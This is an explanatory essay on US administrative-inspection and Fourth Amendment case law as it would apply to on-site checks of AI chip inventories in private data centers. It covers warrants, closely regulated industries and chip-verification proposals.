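# Administrative inspection law and on-site access to private data centers

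## What a regulatory inspection is and what an inspector would check in a data center

A regulatory inspection, or administrative inspection, is an official visit to a business to check whether it is following the rules that govern it. The inspector usually doesn't suspect anyone of wrongdoing. For example, health inspectors visit restaurant kitchens, mine inspectors go underground to look at roof supports, and bank examiners read loan files in a bank's offices.

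Data centers are buildings where companies run large numbers of computers. The largest hold many thousands of accelerators, the chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Several researchers have proposed that governments keep a count of these chips and send inspectors to check it. Most data centers in the United States are private property, and whether an official could lawfully enter one with a day's notice depends on law that courts developed in cases about warehouses, coal mines and junkyards.

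### The legal vocabulary

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as an act of Congress. Statutes tend to be general, so Congress often leaves the details to a regulatory agency, a government body that writes and enforces specific rules for one field. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does it for exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips.

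The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A search is a government intrusion on someone's property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and even a very small act can qualify. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a police officer who was lawfully inside an apartment moved a turntable to read its serial number. The Supreme Court held that moving it was a search, but that looking at what was already in plain sight was not. This distinction matters in a data center because an inspector there would spend much of the day reading serial numbers.

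A warrant is a judge's advance written permission for officials to search a named place for named things. To get one in a criminal case, the police need probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to believe the place contains evidence of a crime. Inspectors rarely have such facts, because they choose sites on a schedule or at random. The courts have therefore accepted an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant if the agency chose the site under a reasonable plan. For a few closely regulated industries, a statute may allow inspection without a warrant.

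An administrative inspection differs from a criminal investigation and from a demand for records. Suppose the law requires owners of accelerators to register them. An inspector who walks the aisles and compares the machines with the register is carrying out an administrative inspection, which is also a search in the constitutional sense. Federal agents who come for a particular server because they think someone stole it are looking for evidence of a crime, and they will normally need a warrant based on probable cause. An agency that orders the company to send in its purchase invoices is demanding records, and nobody enters the building. The company can ordinarily get precompliance review of that demand, which is a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing.

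An inspection is lawful only if a statute authorizes it and the constitution allows officials to carry it out in that way. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so a guard may turn away inspectors who lack statutory authority, even if they plan only a limited inspection. A statute that let officials enter any building at any hour would authorize the inspection but would probably be unconstitutional.

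How the Fourth Amendment applies also depends on whether the business voluntarily lets officials in and on who the visitor is. The amendment restrains only the government, so an auditor whom a company hires under contract is not conducting a search in the constitutional sense. The answer is less clear when the government forces the company to admit an auditor, because a court may treat that person as the government's agent.

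### Who has rights in a data center

Some technology companies own a data center outright, from the land to the chips. Other data centers involve several parties. The owner of the building may be a property company that never touches a server. The operator runs the site, including its power, cooling, guards and doors. Tenants rent space, from a few racks to a whole hall, and keep their own machines there, often in locked cages. Customers run their work or keep their data on the machines, and many never learn which building the machines are in.

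An entry can affect each of these parties differently. Entering the building affects the operator, who controls the premises. Opening a cage affects the tenant who rents it, and under US law a landlord generally cannot consent to a search of space that a tenant has rented. Inspectors who read a machine's logs and storage may learn a great deal about a customer's work, but they would learn almost nothing from looking at the machine's exterior. Even a cooperative operator therefore may not be able to authorize every part of an inspection.

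In a hypothetical case, an agency keeps a compute registry, an official record of who holds large numbers of accelerators and where. It gives 24 hours' notice that two inspectors will check the declared accelerators at a site with 1,000 racks, the steel cabinets that hold servers. The notice alleges no violation. One company runs the site and rents it to three tenants, so at least four companies have a stake in the inspection. If the notice reaches only the operator, the tenants must rely on someone else to tell them.

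### What inspectors would do on site

Much of the work on data center inspections concerns how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, though several of the researchers note that the same methods would serve domestic regulation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave an early list of tasks. Inspectors would match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, confirm that only approved chip models are in use, check that the site's total computing power stays under an agreed limit, look for signs of tampering, and verify the required security measures. They would also read the chips' activity logs and examine records of large training runs.

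Reading logs and training records differs from the other checks because it shows an inspector what the machines are computing. An inspector can do most of the counting from the aisle with a list, without learning this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Under its scheme, organizations would declare the large clusters of AI chips they own and, separately, what they use them for. Declarations of ownership are much less sensitive than declarations of use, which would contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training code, the core intellectual property of an AI company.

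The hypothetical registry covers only ownership. This makes the agency's legal position easier, but a site could pass the inspection while training a model that another rule forbids. Wasil and colleagues concede that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most practical account of a visit. It describes how BIS staff or accredited auditors could check that exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Before the visit, the company would send an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors would compare the number of chips with the number reported, read the serial numbers of a random sample, review the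 site's equipment database, and take photographs stamped with time and location. They would then write a report listing what they verified, any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

These checks require a list to check against, which the US government mostly lacks. Export records show cumulative shipments, not what is in a building today, and the general record-keeping rules for exporters do not require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS does require inventory logs, along with twice-yearly reports, from one group, the data centers it has approved in advance to receive chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore pair inspections with a registry in which operators declare their chips, and inspectors confirm that a random sample of them is present. They estimate that either the registry or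 the inspections could be ready in under a year.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 racks do not contain what the register lists, and that the two inspectors check 60 racks chosen at random. The chance that they miss every bad rack is (950/1000) × (949/999) × … for 60 factors, or about 4 percent. Each inspector would have about a quarter of an hour for each of 30 racks in an eight-hour day, which is feasible if they read only a few numbers in each. If only ten racks are wrong, the chance of missing them all rises to about 54 percent, and the inspectors would have to check nearly 260 racks to bring it down to 5 percent. Two people on a one-day visit could therefore catch large-scale cheating but could easily miss a small diversion.

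The arithmetic also holds only if each label belongs to the machine it is on. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment already shipped, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary.

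The remedies all involve more than looking. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of the people who meet them, examine stickers for tampering and physically probe the equipment to confirm that it works. A stronger test would verify a powered-on chip's identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Under *Hicks*, pulling out a server to test it is a different act from reading a label through a cage door, even when the purpose is the same. Testing a running machine may also interrupt a tenant's work.

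Seals and cameras would cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting tamper-evident seals or packaging on the chips and training cameras on them, in case the owner moves chips after the inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues would put monitoring devices in tamper-evident enclosures and have inspectors, escorted throughout by company staff, examine a random sample of these. A seal would burden a tenant little, but a government camera left in place is hard to describe as a visit, and a statute that authorized only inspections might well not cover it.

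### Looking for undeclared halls

A company could accurately declare 1,000 racks and hide another 200 behind a wall. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that large data centers are full of obvious, specialized equipment such as server racks and cooling plant, but an inspector has to be in the right room to see it. To find hidden rooms, Baker and colleagues borrow a practice from nuclear inspectors, who visit a facility during construction and compare it with its design documents. Because a determined cheater could get around this method, they class it, along with inspections for undeclared clusters generally, as a supplement to stronger checks.

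An inspector can also calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare that with what the site actually uses, a method Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. They admit that it works poorly where old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones, share a building, which is quite likely at a site with three tenants.

The search for hidden halls is also legally the most ambitious item on the list. The imaginary notice covers only "declared accelerators", and whatever lies behind a locked door that appears on no rack map is by definition undeclared. Inspectors would need a broader power to open it. Some proposals would instead narrow the inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would limit international inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect companies' trade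 secrets. That limit is a sensible way to protect tenants, but it would remove most of the chance of finding a hidden hall.

### Short notice and whether it is feasible

Wasil and colleagues distinguish periodic visits from continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are always present, and from challenge inspections, which a treaty body can call at short notice when it suspects a violation. Avellar and Grunewald would base the choice between scheduled and unannounced visits on the risk and the company's record.

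The most demanding version is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify. The highest, AAL-4, should hold up even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditors, and it includes short-notice and regular unannounced inspections of physical facilities. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today. They say it could be ready later, "possibly late 2027," but only if large investments begin soon.

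That estimate is for the whole package, which also includes tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure, chips that can attest to their own state, destructive testing of hardware samples and several audit teams with no shared dependencies. It doesn't apply to the visits alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of twenty mechanisms and puts physical inspection, including surprise visits, in the top category, "currently deployable". It puts a chip registry one category lower, among mechanisms that need engineering work but no fundamental research.

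According to Ansari, the weakness of inspections is that they take many people and cannot monitor a site continuously. Avellar and Grunewald agree, and they would reserve on-site visits for high-risk cases because BIS is short of money and modern technology. They also describe a substitute that does not require entering the site. The agency picks chips at random by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline helps show that the chips were already in the country when the agency made the request.

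Short notice of an inspection works on the same principle, since it leaves little time to set up a hall full of replicas or to object to the inspection. In the 1,000-rack example, the operator and three tenants would have 24 hours to read the notice, find a lawyer and get a hearing before a neutral decision-maker.

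## When an inspector needs a warrant

The operator of the 1,000-rack site can insist on a warrant only if the visit is a search. Entering the server halls over the operator's objection is plainly a search. The Fourth Amendment also covers demands for records, but limits them less strictly. Looking at a site from outside is often not a search, so an agency may learn a good deal about a data center before asking anyone's permission.

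### Watching from outside

The leading case on aerial observation involved Dow Chemical's 2,000-acre plant in Midland, Michigan. Fences, guards and alarms protected the plant, but much of its equipment stood in the open between the buildings. In early 1978 Dow let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspect two power plants there, then refused a second visit. Without applying for a warrant, the EPA hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the plant at 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet with a precision mapping camera.

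In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the EPA did not conduct a search when it photographed a chemical plant from the air. The aircraft had stayed in public airspace, anyone with a plane and an aerial camera could have taken the same pictures, and the pictures showed little more than the outlines of buildings and equipment. The Court also held that the EPA needed no special statutory permission to use a method of observation open to the public.

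The majority limited its ruling. Dow kept its full expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings. The government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment that is not generally available to the public, such as satellites. A device that could hear through walls would raise "far more serious questions". Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, objected that if privacy depends on the method of surveillance, it will shrink as technology improves.

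Fifteen years later, the Court addressed that concern for homes in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under lamps at his home in Oregon. They pointed a thermal imager at the building from a parked car and found the garage roof and one wall unusually warm. The Court held, again by five to four, that this was a search because the government had used a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going in. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that heat enters the public domain once it leaves a building.

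Ordinary photographs taken from a plane are the clearest case in which an agency could observe a data center without a warrant. They would show the size of the buildings, the cooling plant, the generators and any new construction, which would help the agency look for undeclared halls. The wording of *Dow* makes satellite images less certain, but the majority's doubt concerned equipment that the public could not get, and companies now sell detailed satellite images to anyone.

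The law is less clear on thermal images. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the temperature of its cooling equipment roughly indicates how much computing it is doing. The *Kyllo* rule covers homes, and the Court in that case distinguished *Dow* partly because no home stood next to the plant. The government would therefore have a good argument that measuring the heat of chillers on an industrial roof is not a search, but neither case settles the point. Either way, aerial images cannot show serial numbers, so the agency has to enter the building to check the register.

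### Why a routine inspection needs a warrant

For a time inspectors didn't need warrants. In 1959, in *Frank v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a homeowner who had refused to let a health inspector in without a warrant. The Court changed its mind eight years later in a case from San Francisco. On November 6, 1963, a city housing inspector on a routine annual visit to an apartment building learned that a tenant named Camara was living in the back of the ground floor, which the building's permit apparently did not allow. Camara refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, on that day and on two later visits, and the city prosecuted him for refusing.

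In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that San Francisco could not punish a tenant for refusing to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. An occupant cannot tell whether the law requires an inspection of that building, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has proper authority. Under the city's system, the only way to find out was to refuse and risk a conviction. A judge could answer all three questions in advance without second-guessing the city's decision to inspect the neighborhood.

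Camara also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only on evidence of a violation in his particular home. The Court rejected this because faulty wiring and similar dangers are often invisible from outside, so an inspector who needed evidence first would seldom find them. Its decision created the administrative warrant, for which probable cause exists if the agency has reasonable standards for choosing buildings and the building in question meets them. The standards can rest on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area.

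The case also illustrates the rule that a landlord cannot consent for a tenant. The building's manager had let the inspectors into the common areas, but San Francisco did not argue that this consent covered the space Camara rented.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to businesses the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). A man had refused to let the Seattle fire department inspect a locked warehouse during a citywide canvass, and a court had given him a suspended fine of $100. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, reasoning partly from the law on subpoenas, which are formal orders to produce records. An agency may issue a subpoena itself, but the demand must be limited, relevant and specific, and the company can have a court review it before suffering any penalty. The majority thought it would be odd to give a company that protection against a demand for records but not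 against an official at the door. The majority added that officials may inspect businesses in many more situations than homes, and it did not question licensing programs that require an inspection before a business opens.

Justice Tom Clark dissented in both cases. He wrote that a willing magistrate would rubber-stamp the "newfangled" warrants, and he doubted the majority's assurance that few people would refuse entry. He cited figures from San Francisco, where the law required people to let inspectors in and fewer than ten had refused in a year, and from Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary and occupants had refused 2,540 times in 16,171 calls, or about one in six.

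### *Barlow's* and the surprise visit

The issue arose again within a decade, over federal workplace inspections. On September 11, 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) walked into the customer area of Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. Bill Barlow, the company's president, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, turned him away. The government obtained a court order on December 30 and presented it on January 5. Barlow refused again and sued.

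OSHA's statute let inspectors enter workplaces "without delay" and did not require a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that the statute was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed inspections without a warrant. The government had argued that all businesses in interstate commerce were used to federal supervision. The majority replied that accepting this argument would turn the exception for closely regulated industries into the general rule. Without a warrant, an inspector may see only what the public can see. Employees remain free to report what they notice at work, and the government may use their reports. A data center technician who reported unregistered racks could therefore give the agency grounds for a warrant, but the technician's presence in the hall would not entitle an inspector to enter without one.

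The Court then applied the lower standard from *Camara*. OSHA could get a warrant by presenting specific evidence of a violation or by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral sources, such as the number of workers in each industry in an area and how often the agency wanted to carry out inspections there.

The government's best practical argument was that an owner could easily fix or hide many safety violations while the inspector went to find a judge. The majority answered that most businesses would consent, and that OSHA's own regulations already required inspectors to leave and seek a court order after a refusal. If surprise mattered, the agency could get an ex parte warrant after the refusal and return without further notice.

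That last answer is only partly convincing, because an owner who has just sent an inspector away knows that another visit is coming, even without knowing the day. An inspection is a complete surprise only if the agency gets its warrant before the first visit. *Camara* had suggested that inspectors should normally seek a warrant only after being refused entry, but in *See* the Court noted that surprise may be crucial in business inspections and left open whether warrants could be issued in advance.

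OSHA also needed a regulation that let it seek warrants ex parte, meaning without notice to the employer. Six months after *Barlow's*, a federal court in Pennsylvania barred it from seeking such warrants because its rules did not provide for them. OSHA changed the rules within a month but didn't ask for public comments first, so the same court rejected the change, and an appeals court agreed in April 1980. The agency then started over, this time with a comment period. OSHA's *Obtaining Warrants on an Ex Parte Basis and Prior to Attempting Entry* (1980) allowed its staff to seek warrants without notice and, where there was reason to, before anyone had tried to enter. A new agency in charge of a compute registry could avoid this two-year delay by putting both powers in its first set of regulations.

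The comments OSHA received show how businesses use warning of an inspection. Some described employers who shut down equipment when an inspector arrived and restarted it afterwards, or who cut production to reduce dust and fumes. One commenter submitted a company memo telling staff that OSHA was coming the following week and that they had "the advantage of time".

### How much protection such a warrant gives

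Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Barlow's* with two colleagues, thought the warrant the majority required had no real content. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for every warrant, and he thought the Court should not weaken that standard to fit routine inspections into a warrant system. In his view, those inspections had to be judged by whether they were reasonable. He pointed out that the framers had feared sweeping warrants more than warrantless searches.

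Stevens argued on practical grounds that a magistrate would have almost nothing to decide, because the new standard requires only that the visit follow a schedule drawn up by senior officials. Inspectors already carried credentials, which an employer could check with a toll-free call, and the statute limited inspections to working areas and reasonable hours. He concluded that the warrant was "essentially a formality". He also expected more businesses to refuse warrantless inspections once they had the right to, which would push OSHA to get warrants before every visit.

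Stevens was right that an administrative warrant hardly protects a business from being inspected, but it does protect the business from being singled out. In Barlow's, the government stated in its application that the visit was part of an inspection program, but did not describe the program or explain how the company fitted into it. Under the majority's rule, a judge should reject such an application. OSHA reported in its 1980 rule that magistrates had denied some warrant requests and narrowed others.

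Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) pointed out that *Barlow's* could also help inspectors. Because an agency had to prove so little to get a warrant, it could obtain one in advance and inspect a hostile company unannounced. The article still predicted that the decision would hinder enforcement overall, mainly because some businesses were already talking about demanding a warrant every time.

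### Review before a penalty

Officials often do not need a full warrant to obtain records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. Refusal was a crime punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because it gave operators no chance of precompliance review. Police could arrest an operator on the spot for refusing, even if they had already searched the hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing.

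Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion described a procedure that would satisfy the Constitution:

1. The officer fills in an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without needing probable cause. Most owners then hand over the records.
2. An owner who objects files a motion to quash, which is a request to cancel the subpoena, and faces no penalty in the meantime.
3. A neutral decision-maker, who may be an administrative law judge, rules on the objection.
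4. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the records, the officer can guard them until the hearing.

The owner must have an opportunity for review, but a hearing takes place only if the owner objects. Police could also still use an ex parte warrant. Los Angeles had argued that any delay would give hotels time to falsify their registers, but the Court rejected this argument, as it had OSHA's in 1978. It also held that hotels are not a closely regulated industry. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought a quick look through a guest register, with no entry into private areas, was reasonable without any of these steps.

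A compute registry could use the same procedure for rack maps, purchase invoices and shipping logs. *Patel* left the duty to keep records intact, so it would not affect the duty to register. But a statute that let the agency fine an operator on the spot for refusing to comply with a 24-hour notice, without a chance to object first, would have the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance.

Guarding is more difficult. An officer can sit next to a hotel register, but guarding 1,000 racks would mean posting people inside the halls, which is itself an entry, or watching the loading docks from outside. Alternatively, a court can order the company to leave everything as it is. In *In re Anthony Marano*, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois paused a Labor Department inspection warrant in August 2021 to consider the company's objections, and ordered the company not to alter, destroy or tamper with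 evidence in the meantime. Such an order works only if the company obeys it, and in a data center it would also have to bind the tenants, who can erase logs remotely.

### When the real aim is a criminal case

The lower standard of proof makes administrative warrants attractive to officials whose purpose isn't regulatory. On May 7, 2025, the government asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas for an administrative warrant so that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents could enter a private business, including any locked rooms, to find people who were in the country unlawfully and investigate whether the owners were employing them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused to issue the warrant (*In re Sealed Search Warrant Application*, 2025).

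The government relied on *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo*, a 1981 appeals court decision that had allowed such warrants. Edison pointed out that in 1981 employers faced no penalty for hiring unauthorized workers, whereas since 1986 they have faced criminal ones, which made the proposed search "inherently criminal". He also held that officials who want to search for people must use an ordinary criminal warrant. Finally, the application named specific suspects and then asked to search everywhere for anybody, which made it a general warrant of the kind the Fourth Amendment forbids. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that Edison turned down a second, similar application on June 9. (ICE also issues documents of its own called administrative warrants. No judge reviews these, and as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *A Workplace Hypothetical* explains, they do not let agents into private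 areas without the employer's consent.)

The ruling comes from one magistrate judge and binds no other court, and appeals courts in Washington and California have reached the opposite conclusion. Its first reason is also too broad. If the possibility of a criminal penalty ruled out an administrative warrant, few regulators could get one. The Supreme Court observed in *Camara* that cities enforced their fire, health and housing codes through criminal penalties, and it approved the lower standard anyway.

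The decision is more persuasive as a warning about purpose and breadth. Smuggling AI chips is a crime, and an agency that inspects data centers will sometimes find evidence of it. That should not be a problem if the agency chose the site by lottery to check the register. A tip that a site has broken the registration rules doesn't rule out an administrative warrant either, since under *Barlow's* specific evidence of a violation can support one. But if officials already suspect a particular tenant of smuggling and want proof for a prosecution, they should get a criminal warrant and would be unwise to describe the visit as a stock check.

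### A warrant for the 1,000-rack site

If Congress has created the registry and authorized inspections, but the operator turns the two inspectors away at the gate, their agency needs a warrant.

The agency first needs a plan that it wrote before it had this site in mind. If the register lists 120 sites, the plan could require yearly visits to the 20 sites with at least 1,000 racks and to 20 of the other 100, chosen by lottery. A second lottery would pick the week of each visit, so that officials could not time a visit to punish a company and the company could not predict it. The plan may also account for risk. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cannabis Facility Loses Bid to Block Biden-Era OSHA Inspection* (2025), a magistrate judge in New Jersey refused in March 2025 to quash OSHA's warrant for a cannabis facility because the agency had followed a neutral plan when it selected the facility for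 its high rate of reported injuries. A registry agency could similarly give priority to sites that use much more power than their declared chips should draw, if it applies the same formula to every site.

Under this plan, the agency would make 40 visits a year. If operators refused as often as Portland householders did, it would need about six warrants a year. Data center companies have more lawyers than householders do and may refuse more often, but even if they refused every visit, 40 warrant applications a year would be a small burden.

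In the affidavit, a sworn statement, an official would tell the judge which section of the statute authorizes the visit, how the plan works, and how and when this site was selected under it. The official would attach the plan and the lottery record, since a bare assertion like the one in the Barlow's application would not be enough. The official would also state when the inspectors came, who refused them entry and what reason that person gave, but would not need to allege that any chip is missing.

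The warrant's scope needs the most care. A sensible warrant would name the operator and all three tenants. It would let two inspectors enter the halls and cages with company escorts, during working hours on two consecutive days. They could read and photograph the labels on 60 racks that they choose at random on arrival, and compare them with the site's equipment database. The warrant would also list the records they may see. *Barlow's* says documents especially need precise limits, and the order in that case, which covered all "records, files, papers" bearing on compliance, is a poor model. If the inspectors want to pull out servers to test them or look into rooms missing from the rack map, the application should request this separately and explain why. The application should also state that the inspectors will not read stored data or logs of what the machines are computing.

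No rule sets how long it takes to get a warrant after a refusal. In the Barlow's case, the government got a court order 110 days after the refusal, using a procedure that gave the company notice and a hearing. An ex parte application can be much faster. If the agency's lawyers have the plan and a draft affidavit ready, they could plausibly file within two or three working days of the refusal, and a magistrate might sign the same day or take a few days more. The inspectors would then return about a week after their first visit, which is enough time for a dishonest company to fill 50 empty racks with dummy servers.

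If the company contests the warrant, the delay can be much longer. In *Anthony Marano*, the judge issued the warrant on July 28, 2021, paused it on August 4 and heard argument on August 6, and rulings in the case continued into 2022. The cannabis company in New Jersey blocked OSHA in 2024 and lost its motion in March 2025, which delayed the inspection by at least two and a half months.

The agency would therefore do better to get the warrant before it sends anyone. Its inspectors could then give a day's notice, or none, and show the warrant at the gate. Most companies would probably let them in. A determined company could still refuse and go to court, as OSHA acknowledged in 1980. Inspectors don't normally force their way in, so the agency would then ask the judge to hold the company in contempt and, on the same day, to order the operator and its tenants to leave the hardware and logs untouched.

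## The exception for closely regulated industries

An agency needs no warrant, before or after a refusal, if the business belongs to a closely regulated industry and the inspection statute has strict enough limits. The Supreme Court has recognized four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards.

### Liquor

The exception began with a New York caterer licensed to serve alcohol. A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party there noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax. Agents came back during another party, looked through the cellar without the manager's consent, and asked to see a locked storeroom. The company's president refused to open it and asked whether they had a warrant. They said they didn't need one, broke the lock, and took bottles that they apparently suspected someone had illegally refilled.

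Federal law let tax officials enter a liquor dealer's premises during business hours to examine records and stock, and a dealer who refused had to forfeit $500. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the government that Congress could authorize these inspections without a warrant. The Court relied on the history of liquor inspections. An English law of 1660 let officials enter brewing houses on demand, and Massachusetts had a similar law by 1692. In 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress gave federal officers broad powers to inspect distilleries without a warrant.

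The caterer still won, because Congress had made it an offense to refuse entry but had not authorized agents to break in. Without a warrant, they could only seek the fine. The chief justice, one of three dissenters, thought a dishonest dealer hiding a large illegal stock would happily pay $500, which was then the price of four or five cases of spirits. For the same reason, a fine for turning inspectors away from a data center would have to be very large to deter refusals.

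### Firearms

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception to gun dealing, which had a much shorter history of regulation. A city policeman and a Treasury agent had visited the pawnshop of a dealer federally licensed to sell sporting weapons. The agent inspected the books and asked to see a locked gun storeroom. When the dealer asked about a warrant, the agent gave him a copy of the section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that let officials enter during business hours to examine records, guns and ammunition. "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay," the dealer replied, and unlocked the door. The agent found two sawed-off rifles that the license did not cover.

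An appeals court threw out the evidence because the dealer had only given in to a claim of authority. The Supreme Court held that the search did not require consent because a valid statute authorized it and carefully limited its time, place and scope. The Court compared a dealer who steps aside to avoid criminal prosecution under the Act to a householder who is shown a valid warrant.

The Court also explained why requiring a warrant would hinder inspections. In *See*, the Seattle warehouse case, inspectors were looking for building defects, which are hard to hide or fix quickly. But an inspector checking a gun dealer's stock has to come unannounced, and perhaps often. A warrant flexible enough to allow that would give the dealer almost no protection. The Court thought the intrusion on privacy was limited because the dealer had chosen the business, accepted a license, and received an updated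 copy of the rules every year.

Justice William O. Douglas, who had written the *Colonnade* opinion, dissented. The two statutes had almost the same wording, and he considered any search over the owner's objection forcible, even if no one broke a lock. Congress has since limited routine warrantless compliance inspections of gun dealers to one in any 12 months.

### Mining

The mining case came three years after *Barlow's*, and the statute was much more specific than OSHA's. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 required inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, every surface mine at least twice, and mines that gave off explosive gases every 5, 10 or 15 days, at irregular intervals. Inspectors also had to return to check that owners had corrected earlier violations and come at once if a miner reported an imminent danger. The Act prohibited advance notice.

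In July 1978 an inspector went to the quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company in Wisconsin to check whether it had fixed 25 violations. About an hour into the visit, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, demanded a warrant and stopped the inspection. The Act prohibited forcible entry, so the inspector issued a citation, which led to a proposed civil penalty of $1,000. The Labor Department then sued for an order barring the company from refusing another inspection.

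In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court approved warrantless mine inspections by eight votes to one. Unlike OSHA's statute, which covered nearly every employer and left officials to decide whom to visit and how often, the mining statute covered one dangerous industry and fixed the minimum number of visits. Its safety standards were all in the Act or in published regulations. The Court deferred to Congress's judgment that requiring warrants would undercut enforcement. That judgment rested on a Senate report about how easily mine owners could conceal hazards if they had warning.

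The lawsuit that followed a refusal also counted in the statute's favor, because it let the owner argue that a search exceeded the inspectors' authority or ask for special protection. The Court cited a case in which a judge had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. AI companies would want similar orders, and a statute modeled on the mining law would let them ask a court for them.

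Dewey's lawyers argued that quarries had come under federal safety inspection only in 1966 and so had no long tradition of regulation. The Court answered that how long an industry has been regulated often matters but cannot be decisive. Otherwise, it reasoned, the government could never inspect a new industry such as nuclear power without a warrant, no matter how dangerous the industry was or how carefully Congress designed the inspections. That passage is the best authority for applying the exception to an industry as young as large-scale AI computing.

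Justice Potter Stewart dissented. *Barlow's* had justified the exception by saying that people who enter a trade with a long history of close supervision accept inspection as part of it. Stewart pointed out that this makes no sense for an owner who was already in business when the inspections began. On the majority's reasoning, he wrote, Congress could avoid the Fourth Amendment one industry at a time by calling each one dangerous, regulating it heavily and then inspecting it without warrants. Justice William Rehnquist shared some of these doubts and agreed with the result only because most of the quarry, unlike a server hall, was visible without going onto the property.

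### Junkyards and the *Burger* test

Joseph Burger ran a junkyard in Brooklyn, an open lot behind a high metal fence, where he took cars apart and sold the parts. Around noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes officers from the New York police's Auto Crimes Division came in and asked for his license and his "police book", the record of vehicles and parts that state law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer, found that some were stolen, and arrested him.

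A New York statute allowed any police officer, or any agent of the motor vehicles commissioner, to examine a vehicle dismantler's records and vehicles during business hours. Refusal was a misdemeanor. New York's highest court struck the provision down, finding that its real purpose was to help the police look for stolen property. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3 and set out the analysis that courts still use.

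A court first asks whether the industry is closely regulated. If it is, the owner has a reduced expectation of privacy, and an inspection without a warrant is reasonable provided that it meets three conditions:

1. A substantial government interest must lie behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection program must be certain and regular enough in its application to be an adequate substitute for a warrant. The statute has to tell owners that inspections will take place and what they may cover, and it has to limit the inspectors' discretion in time, place and scope.

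On the first step, the majority pointed out that dismantlers had to register, pay a fee, keep the police book and display their registration number, or face criminal penalties. Many other states had similar laws. New York's rules for dismantlers dated only from 1973, and the inspection power from 1979, but the majority treated the trade as a new branch of the junk business, which had been subject to inspection in Brooklyn for at least 140 years.

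The majority readily found that the statute met all three conditions. Owners had reported more than 130,000 cars stolen in New York in 1976, with losses above $225 million, and junkyards were the main market for stolen vehicles and parts. Stolen parts pass through a yard quickly, so inspectors had to arrive without warning. The statute limited them to business hours, one type of business, and the required records and the vehicles those records covered. It set no maximum number of visits, but the majority did not think this omission made it unconstitutional.

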